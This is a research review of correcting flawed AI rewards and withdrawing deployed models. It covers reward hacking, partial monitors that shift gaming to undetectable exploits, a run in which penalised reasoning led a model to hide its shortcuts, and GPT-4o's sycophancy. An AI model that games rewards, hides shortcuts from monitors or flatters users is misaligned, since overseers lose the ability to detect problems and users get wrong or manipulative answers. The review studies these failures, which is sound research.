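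The experiment offers little evidence that banning loopholes made matters worse. In the main comparisons, Liu and colleagues did not train a model by reinforcement learning with the loopholes left open, so we can't tell how many loopholes such a model would have found or how much damage it would have done. Since scores mostly peaked early, the bans may have left the model with loopholes that raised its score less. In that case, the bans would have reduced the damage without eliminating it.

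### Repairing a reward model

For tasks such as counselling or fiction, no program can check whether an answer is good. Developers may instead use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues used a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences to train a language model to write counselling replies.

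The reward model's scores rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the quality score on an outside benchmark of mental health conversations rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. One such reply is harmless, but a counsellor who starts replies this way in most conversations sounds mechanical.

The researchers listed habits that the reward model seemed to favour. To repair the model, they added about 15,000 pairs of replies to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed habits and the other had at least one. They then trained the language model with the repaired reward model. The quality of its replies again rose and then fell, and most of the habits it developed differed from those in the first run.

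This is good evidence that repairing known flaws does not remove unknown ones. It is weaker evidence about what happens to a model that has already adapted, because the second run seems to have restarted from the original language model. Baldo and colleagues also describe the same pattern of decline as before, rather than a worse one. Their repaired reward model predicted people's preferences about as accurately as the old one (78.6 per cent versus 78.5).

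Continual correction worked better than a single repair. In another run, a separate language model read 32 replies every five training steps and could add one new penalty for a habit the reward model appeared to reward. A smaller model checked every training reply against the current list of penalised habits. The table compares this method with using the original reward model alone, and includes a second experiment on short stories. The benchmarks for the two tasks use different scales.

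| Reward | Counselling, best score | Counselling, final score | Stories, best score | Stories, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Some habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system then dropped the penalties for them. The most common ones continued at low rates. By the end of training, counselling replies showed fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without the penalties.

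The model that proposed the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, so it might have scored replies higher for following its own advice. But the advantage remained when a different model graded the replies, with final scores of 4.06 against 3.54. The gain was largest for natural, unformulaic communication, which the penalties targeted most directly. Averaged over the later part of training, that score rose by 1.14, while the score for clinical accuracy rose by 0.19.

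Baldo and colleagues' method and Liu and colleagues' bans both dealt with exploits as they appeared, but the results were very different. One likely reason is that most of the reward in Baldo and colleagues' method still came from the reward model, which rewarded many features of a good reply. A language model that stopped a penalised behaviour could therefore increase its reward by improving its replies in other ways.

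### Exploits that the monitor misses

Khalifa and colleagues could detect every exploit in their puzzles. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes a version of the same task in which the developer could detect only some exploits. That experiment used a different model, Qwen3-8B, and a monitor that recognised one of the three available kinds of exploit. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model used an exploit in 4.7 per cent of its attempts.

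Without correction, the model came to use the detectable exploit in most attempts. When the researchers penalised answers that the monitor flagged, this exploit disappeared, but the model used one of the undetectable exploits in about 26 per cent of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using exploits. Conditional misalignment creates a similar risk.

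The penalty still reduced the total amount of gaming. Uncorrected training also left the model much worse than it started at puzzles that allowed no exploits, and two of the three runs collapsed. Judged by the model's behavior, the penalty was better than no correction.

An incomplete correction could do more damage than leaving the exploit visible, because developers lose information about the gaming. Undetectable exploits rose from less than 3 per cent of attempts to about 26 per cent, while the monitor's alarms fell to zero. A developer who saw gaming in most attempts would probably refuse to release the model, but one who saw no alarms might release it, and users would then receive wrong answers about a quarter of the time because of the hidden exploit.

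The researchers found the same tendency in six simpler tasks with a very small model. In one, answers earned a bonus for containing any of four unnecessary words, but the monitor detected only three. The model penalised for flagged answers consistently used the fourth. Removing flagged answers from training instead of penalising them also led to gaming that was almost entirely undetectable.

But the researchers chose tasks and monitors for which they knew penalties would fail in this way. Their results show that partial detection can shift gaming to exploits the monitors miss, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The monitors were also simple rules, not language models that might recognise unfamiliar exploits.

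### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of gaming, and some models mention the shortcut they are about to take. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

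Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), taken from a small run that was not part of any released model. During training, terms related to gaming became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with gaming became 26 per cent more common in its answers. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

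The 61 per cent fall is in the use of certain terms, not in the number of shortcuts the model took openly. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a sample at the start, the 26 per cent increase would bring the total to 1,260 in a similar sample at the end. It would have left 112 unmentioned at first and about 459 later, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. These figures are rough because Google measured features associated with gaming, not all of which are shortcuts. They suggest that unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, although most shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning.

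If two answers take the same shortcut and only one mentions it, a penalty triggered by the mention leaves that answer with a lower reward. Training then makes the other answer more likely, even if the model has no wish to deceive.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning could no longer influence the reward. Mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Cheng's quotation does not give the number of shortcuts in the comparison run, so the 26 per cent increase could have happened without the penalty.

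The accidental penalty was also a flawed incentive, because the model could avoid it by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. This made gaming harder to detect than in the other run, which is a harm. But shortcuts could still earn a reward in this run, so the result does not show that a model silently keeps using an exploit after the exploit stops earning a reward.

Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Removing such a penalty after training might not make a model reason openly again, just as ending the bonus for goblins would not remove the goblins.

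Training can change a model's reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend on that reasoning. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment with stories, the reward model scored only the finished story, but the share of reasoning that named the website the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent when the researchers used no penalties.

### Removing what the model learned

The gradient-routing study also tested a way to avoid pushing a model towards hidden exploits. The researchers added two small sets of new weights to Qwen3-8B. Training changed only the first set when the monitor flagged an answer, and both sets otherwise. After training, they deleted the first set.

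Unlike a penalty, this method leaves the flawed reward unchanged during training. Detectable exploits continue to earn as much as undetectable ones, so training does not push the model toward the undetectable ones. The developer removes the adaptation after training instead of withdrawing the incentive that produced it.

Before the deletion, the model used the detectable exploit in up to 38 per cent of its attempts. Afterwards, gaming of every kind was close to zero. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the exploit-free puzzles than it had before reinforcement learning, roughly matching the best alternatives. Deletion was not enough without the separation. When the researchers trained both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still gamed about 22 per cent of its attempts.

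The method has drawbacks. Some useful skills may end up in the weights that the developer deletes, and the model often did worse at the intended task than one trained with a penalty. In most of the experiments, the researchers also trained the second set of weights separately, on tasks without exploits or with a penalty. Without this extra training, the model performed badly in several of the small tasks. In some settings, the model was producing only exploits before the deletion. It then had no honest answers to learn from, so deleting the exploit could not give it the missing skill.

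Wu and Tang instead reduced the reward for answers when the model's internal activity looked like taking a shortcut. They found this pattern by comparing the model's responses to pairs of everyday sentences, so they did not need examples of tampering. Their measure of the pattern ranked a tampering answer above a non-tampering one 97 per cent of the time. Similar measures of wordiness, formality and coding style did little better than chance.

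A model could also game a penalty based on its internal activity by learning to produce the exploit with a weaker shortcut pattern. Wu and Tang partly guarded against this by penalising only scores above the group's average, so that an unusually low score earned no bonus. They report that the penalty suppressed tampering more reliably than blocking the pattern while the model wrote its answers. Their models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently.

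## Training experiments on abrupt and gradual changes of objective

Correcting a reward helps only if the model can still learn from the corrected reward. Researchers call a network's ability to learn something new its plasticity, and a network that trains on one objective after another can lose some of it. Losing plasticity is different from forgetting, because the network may still do its old task well but learn the next one slowly or not at all.

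If sudden changes of objective cause this loss, developers have a reason to phase out a flawed reward gradually. According to the earlier pace calculation, a slow withdrawal is better only when large steps do disproportionate damage, which these experiments can test. But the researchers mostly replaced one legitimate task with another, and no model was gaming its reward. The results are therefore evidence about how fast to withdraw a reward, but not about whether an exploit persists afterward.

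### Why a network becomes slower to learn

Researchers first saw the problem more than two decades ago and have since proposed several causes. One is dormant neurons. A neuron combines numbers from other neurons and passes on a result. If that result is zero for almost every input, there is no signal for training to adjust it, so the neuron stays inactive and the network has less capacity to learn. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) followed simulated robots through 400 million steps of training. With a standard training method, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily, then faster after 200 to 300 million steps, when performance also began to fall. Resetting little-used neurons kept the share almost flat.

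Another proposed cause is that the weights grow. Many networks rescale their internal signals, so that multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The effect of an adjustment then depends on its size relative to the weights. An adjustment of 0.1 changes weights with an overall size of 10 by 1 per cent, but changes weights that have grown to 40 by only 0.25 per cent. According to *SingularClip* (2026), this can eventually stall learning.

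The training software can also cause trouble after a change of task, because its running averages from earlier steps may point the wrong way. And a network may have memorised its early examples instead of learning anything general from them.

None of these explanations covers all the evidence. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) cites research that found no consistent relationship between weight size and plasticity. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues reset dormant neurons in one simulated robot, which cut their share from 40 to 12 per cent, but such resets did not reliably improve performance across eight tasks.

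### Fading one task into the next

Most of this research used sudden changes of task. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the suddenness contributed to the loss of plasticity. They kept the tasks the same and varied only how abruptly one replaced another.

In Liu and Mou's first benchmark, a network memorises random labels for a set of images and then has to learn new random labels for the same images. To make the change gradual, they faded out the old label before fading in the new one. For example, with ten possible labels, an image might change from "3" to "7". A quarter of the way through, the target is 55 per cent "3" and 5 per cent each of the others. Halfway through, each label has 10 per cent. Three quarters of the way through, the target is 55 per cent "7" and 5 per cent each of the others.

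In the second benchmark, each new task shuffles the pixels of every image in a new order, and the gradual version blends the old and new images. The other two benchmarks use text, where blending makes less sense, so Liu and Mou mixed examples from the old and new tasks and gradually increased the new task's share. They used 50 intermediate steps for every change of task.

| Benchmark | After sudden changes | After gradual changes |
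|---|---|---|
| Random labels for handwritten digits | Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to guessing within 50 tasks | Almost no loss until task 35, then a slight one |
| Shuffled pixels in handwritten characters | Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent over 100 tasks | Among the two best results of all the methods tested |
| Random text strings to memorise | Scores declined as tasks accumulated | Best result of all the methods tested |
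| A cipher based on pairs of letters | Score on new examples fell to 20 per cent after 50 tasks | Close to perfect, level with the best other methods |

In the digit and cipher experiments, making each change in two steps reduced the loss of plasticity, but a substantial loss remained. Smaller steps preserved more plasticity.

These differences are large, but they appeared only after many changes. When the changes were sudden, accuracy dropped markedly after about 20 tasks with the digits and 12 with the cipher. Correcting a flawed reward once is like making only the first of these changes, and the benchmarks give little evidence that a single sudden change does harm. The results are more worrying for a developer who revises the reward every few weeks and keeps training the same model.

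Liu and Mou explain the benefit by treating a network's error as the height of a landscape, where each position is one setting of the weights. Training moves the network downhill into a valley. A sudden change of task reshapes the landscape and can leave the network stuck in a hollow where the error is still high. After a small change, the network is still inside its old valley and can follow the lowest point as it shifts.

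They prove that this works if the valley is smooth and bowl-shaped and each step distorts the landscape only slightly. But they assume that each new landscape is a stretched or rotated version of the last, which guarantees that a good solution stays nearby. There may be no good solution nearby after a reward is corrected, since the best honest behaviour can be very different from the exploit.

A standard penalty on large weights was an alternative to gradual change on the two larger sets of images, where it kept a bigger network's accuracy nearly perfect despite sudden changes. The text experiments used a language model cut down to a single processing block, so they are weak evidence about the models that companies deploy.

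### Larger language models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) used more realistic text and models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting those that store the vocabulary). Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens (fragments of text) per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

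At first, training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model held out until the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is close to an earlier finding that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, although those models had not switched between tasks.

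The decline was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages, with no change of task. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test, compared with 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated. This comparison is rough because the first tests came at different points in training. Sudden changes may hasten the loss, but they cannot be its only cause. A slow withdrawal would not prevent the part that comes from long training.

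### Too much copying before reward

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on worked examples before training it with rewards (reinforcement learning). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested what happens if the first stage goes on too long. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematical examples for 2 passes through the data and another for 32, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks. The last row gives the score when the researchers partly restored the over-trained model's original weights before reinforcement learning.

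| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, partly restored | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The over-trained model scored slightly higher at the start but lower by the end, so its initial test scores did not reveal the problem. It had come to assign very high probability to its top choice for each next word. GRPO has little to compare when a model writes nearly the same answer every time, but this cannot fully explain the result, because the over-trained model had a stronger training signal and its weights still moved less.

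To restore the model, the researchers averaged its weights with those of the original and reset the few neurons that contributed most to its overconfidence. This almost halved its score at first, but reinforcement learning more than made up the loss. The restored model finished only half a point above the one that had never been over-trained, so the gain of 12.1 is less impressive than it looks. In a second experiment, with a larger model that used software tools, the over-trained version finished only 1.3 points behind.

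Thirty-two passes is deliberately extreme, but a developer trying to correct a habit that a model learned from a great many examples may still find that a better reward works slowly, which is another reason to keep old checkpoints. Averaging the model with an earlier checkpoint might also weaken the habit, but the researchers did not test that.

### When rewards ignore the answers

Some flawed rewards are close to random, as when a faulty grader marks answers without regard to their quality. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) tested whether such rewards slow a model's later learning. The design comes from a 1967 experiment in which dogs that could stop electric shocks later learned to escape them, while most dogs given the same shocks with no way to stop them did not.

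Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a game with two turns, each answered A or B. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, and seldom for anything else. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new version of the game with different letters.

The copies whose answers had determined the rewards learned faster in all eight pairs. They improved by an average of 4.0 points more, where 100 points is one full reward. Both groups reached the same level after 16 training updates, so they differed only in speed. In a second experiment, both copies trained on identical answers written in advance, and only the link between answers and rewards differed. There, the advantage was 8.7 points, on a different scale.

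The twins learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, so they had not been damaged, and most of the difference was a benefit to the other group. This suggests that a period of meaningless rewards wastes an opportunity but does not make the next correction harder. However, the training lasted only 64 updates, and much longer exposure could be worse.

A gamed reward is a different case because an exploit earns its reward reliably. In Schulz's terms, a model that games its reward resembles the copy that learned faster, so it might be quicker to correct. But when Schulz repeated the first experiment from eight other starting models, the faster copy's advantage nearly disappeared on the task that rewarded the opposite sequence, A and then B. All the copies had been practising that sequence in another game, so they had less left to learn.

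### A runner that had to turn round

Lee and colleagues give the clearest example of a temporary drop in performance. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to run forwards, then abruptly began rewarding it for running backwards after a million training steps. Its score collapsed and then recovered as it learned the new goal. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a robot that has learned to run forwards will at first score very badly when it is rewarded for running backwards.

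The researchers tested whether slowly increasing all rewards, by 2 per cent every 100,000 steps, helps a robot adapt. The method trains on a store of past attempts, and the increase gives recent ones more weight. In eight runs of each kind, robots with rising rewards recovered faster during the first 200,000 steps after the switch. Later the two groups performed about equally well.

This looks like a transition harm that a developer can shorten without slowing the change itself. But no robot in the experiment learned to run backwards from the start, so the results cannot show whether the first million steps left a lasting handicap. Lee and colleagues also did not try changing the goal gradually.

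Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe another way to speed up adaptation, which is to temporarily make each training update larger relative to the network's weights. With this method, an image classifier first trained on a tenth of its data did as well as one trained on all of it from the start. In video games, scores fell after each increase but recovered, usually faster than after resetting parts of the network. The method was unstable in some games, and it worked better when the researchers stopped the increases early in training.

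### Sudden changes of reward that may be safe

A sudden change can also help. *DeepDiver* (2025) trained a language model to search the web, at first with a lenient reward. When progress stopped after about 80 training steps, the researchers kept the lenient reward for one copy of the model and switched another copy to a stricter one. On one set of questions, the first copy's score then fell by 7 points, while the second copy's score improved.

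The two rewards in that experiment presumably gave similar scores to most answers. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which compares sudden and gradual switches in robot training, suggests that a model may tolerate a faster change when the old reward forms part of the new one than when the tasks are unrelated, because both rewards push it in partly the same direction. Rewards overlap in this way when developers remove a small bonus from an otherwise sound reward, but not when they replace a reward that the model earned almost entirely by tampering with its tests.

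Phasing out a reward can also be hard, because under GRPO a shrinking bonus may keep almost its full effect. A developer could instead follow Liu and Mou's text experiments and apply the corrected reward to a growing share of the questions. But the model would keep learning the exploit from the remaining questions, and these experiments give little reason to accept that when making a single correction.

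## What happened when rewards and models were withdrawn in deployed AI

A developer who corrects a deployed model has to consider its users as well as the model's learned behavior. OpenAI has published accounts of two flawed rewards that affected ChatGPT, and correcting them seems to have done little harm. Users protested far more when the company replaced GPT-4o, which many of them had used for over a year.

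### How the goblins spread

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, some users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that it used "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before the release, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One of the choices, "Nerdy", came with instructions to use language playfully.

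OpenAI had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this personality. Staff compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward was flawed because a model could get a higher reward by mentioning a goblin, whether or not doing so improved the answer.

The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward had applied only to responses with them. During training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion in both kinds of response.

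Such a habit can spread further because OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly on answers that models have written. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 answers for the next round of fine-tuning, including 1,000 from Nerdy training. If 300 of those 1,000 mention goblins, but only 90 of the other 9,000 do, goblins appear in 3.9 per cent of the whole set, compared with 1 per cent of ordinary answers. A model fine-tuned on the whole set may then mention goblins about four times as often in ordinary conversation. If its answers go into the next set, the habit can persist or grow without any further reward.

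After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, its GPT-5.4 Thinking model mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Its fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and staff found that the habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

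OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, for GPT-5.5 to avoid the creatures. The instruction discourages the habit but doesn't remove it from the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

GPT-5.5 shows that retiring the setting in which a habit is most visible may not keep the habit out of the next model. It doesn't clearly show whether a habit outlasts its reward, because the faulty reward may still have been in use when GPT-5.5's training began. The training experiments showed that ending a reward doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. A new model can also learn the habit from old answers.

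The extra goblins in GPT-5.5 were a lasting but mostly harmless effect of the reward, not of its withdrawal. Some people who had chosen the Nerdy personality presumably missed it, but OpenAI describes no other downside of the correction.

### A rollback after three days

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so a model can earn this reward without being helpful.

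OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. As in the theory of the second best, the effect of one incentive depended on the others around it. The results of the company's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

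By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model's flattery was a problem. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody had used the update for more than about five days, so few people can have come to rely on it heavily, and the rollback returned users to a version they already knew. These are unusually good conditions for a withdrawal, and OpenAI reports no damage from it. However, it doesn't describe any attempt to measure the rollback's effect on users, and some who had liked the update may have been disappointed.

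The rollback removed only one update, and some of GPT-4o's tendency to please users remained. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for a "complacent, people-pleasing communication style".

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, and most users lost access to GPT-4o at once. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

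Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and had preferred the model's warmth and conversational style.

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in September 2025 that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Wu describes this switching as a new cause of protest. OpenAI had in effect withdrawn GPT-4o from some of the conversations that mattered most to its admirers, while keeping it for other uses.

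On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered better support for creative work and more control over warmth and tone. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks.

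A share of 0.1 per cent would still be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure understates demand if it includes people on free accounts, who could not choose GPT-4o. But it suggests that most people had moved to newer models before the final withdrawal.

Like the withdrawal of OxyContin, the retirement of GPT-4o removed a product that people had come to depend on, not just a flawed incentive. Rewards for pleasing users may have helped make GPT-4o so likeable, but OpenAI has documented the thumbs-up reward only for the April update, which it reversed before retiring the model. People also valued GPT-4o for its creativity and other qualities that were not flaws. The case is therefore better evidence about how losing a model affects users who have adapted to it than about the effects of correcting a model's rewards.

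### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted on X (formerly Twitter) from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of them and found that about 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, such as by calling it a friend. About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and 6 per cent expressed both.

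Most of the posts (59 per cent) fitted none of the study's ten categories. Among those that fitted at least one, about two thirds expressed attachment. These 402 posts came from at most 381 people, because all the posts in the study came from 381 accounts.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared Japanese and English reactions during the first 48 hours. Naito searched for mentions of GPT-4o, mostly on X, and classified 74 Japanese and 76 English posts with help from another OpenAI model. Wu studied a much longer period and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the withdrawn model, to classify #keep4o posts in 38 languages.

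| Study | Posts classified | Period | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% expressed it |
| Naito | 76 in English | 8–9 August 2025 | 38% expressed it |
| Naito | 74 in Japanese | 8–9 August 2025 | 78% expressed it |
| Wu | 57,419 in many languages | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% gave it as a reason to keep GPT-4o |

The percentages differ partly because the studies counted different things. Wu's figure covers only posts that used trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship as an argument for keeping GPT-4o. Most posts gave no explicit reason. Among the 22,879 that did, 37 per cent gave a reason of this kind, 31 per cent cited the quality or style of GPT-4o's responses, and 28 per cent said that no other model was an adequate substitute.

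The difference between languages in Naito's sample is too large to be due to chance. Naito suggests that Japanese culture puts more emphasis on relationships, while English speakers more often turned to protest, irony or jokes. But the study did not test this explanation, and the two groups of posters may have differed in other ways, such as how they had used ChatGPT. The sample was only 150 posts, nearly all from one social network, so it provides little evidence about Japanese or English-speaking users in general.

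These percentages don't measure what share of GPT-4o users felt attached to it. People who were indifferent to the change or preferred GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o. A few enthusiastic people could also have written many of the posts. Wu's full collection of 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. Lai adds that people on social media write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

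Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. In Lai's collection, 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used language about rights or consent, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half made a claim about rights. These are associations in a small group of posts, but they suggest that giving people a choice might have reduced the protest even if it left their attachment unchanged.

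Posts using #keep4o rose sharply again after the January announcement and peaked around the retirement in February. The six months of extra access had therefore not ended the protest, although far fewer people seem to have been using GPT-4o by then. Posting then declined gradually, which would fit a transition harm that fades as people readjust, but people may also have stopped posting because they no longer expected OpenAI to reverse the decision.

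### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters complained that the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times on each of three OpenAI models, using the same user messages each time, and an automated system scored all 2,100 responses. The table shows average scores out of 10.

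| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting that someone was in danger, but somewhat more likely to give advice that they should have left to a professional.

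The models differed more within individual conversations than on average. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm becomes increasingly distressed. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o was safer, scoring 9.68 for its advice compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. Each comparison used only five runs per model.

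Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what had changed. That goes further than their evidence, because users can miss a model's humour, tone or familiar way of working even if its replacement is just as empathetic. All three models also scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room to detect a difference. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's less predictable replies produced more memorable moments, but they did not test this on users.

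The first author founded the company that runs the scoring system, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation, and most paying users would have been offered a different model in place of GPT-4o. The researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers. Wu found no fixed copy there of the later version used in ChatGPT, so the researchers may have tested a different version from the one people missed.

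Even so, the test shows why any comparison between keeping and withdrawing a model has to cover several kinds of harm. A user who felt comforted by GPT-4o could not know how well it would recognise a crisis. Replacing it may have improved crisis recognition but slightly increased the risk of bad advice.

### Replika's earlier withdrawal

Replika is an app that offers an AI companion, which some users treat as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for everyone, including adults who had paid for it. Companions that had previously joined in now responded to sexual messages with "let's change the subject".

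*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit during January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the app update to 141 a day afterwards. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, because the forums became much busier. The negative share of all posts rose from about 25 to 38 per cent.

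The researchers also looked at the same weeks of 2022, when the negative share barely changed, and at another Replika update in June 2023, after which it fell slightly. These comparisons make it likely that the removal caused the anger and sadness on the forums. They don't cover users who never posted, and some of the change may come from a change in who was posting.

In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing their companion, a pet and several favourite products. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for the companion, 75 for the pet and less than 64 for every product. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their Replika as at losing a favourite app or car, so their higher expected mourning for the companion seems to reflect more than annoyance at losing a product. But they were predicting their feelings, and most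 came from communities of committed users.

On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the order, Replika grandfathered its earlier users by letting only those who had joined before February return to the old version. The forum data stop at the end of February, so they cannot show whether the restoration relieved the distress or whether the distress would have faded anyway.

Replika's withdrawal seems to have upset people more than the change to GPT-5 did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts about the two. Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language associated with poor mental health, and more often described their companion's personality as completely lost. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health in their posts.

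This makes sense if the harm depends on what people used the model for. Someone who treated the model as a romantic partner may be more upset by losing its familiar responses than someone who has to rewrite a few prompts. But the comparison doesn't show that withdrawal caused all the distress in the posts, because people who were already unhappy may have been more likely to become attached to the model in this way.

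### The alleged cost of keeping GPT-4o

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to a case record on the Japanese website Remember Who Did What, which cites an Associated Press report, the suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively agreeable and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

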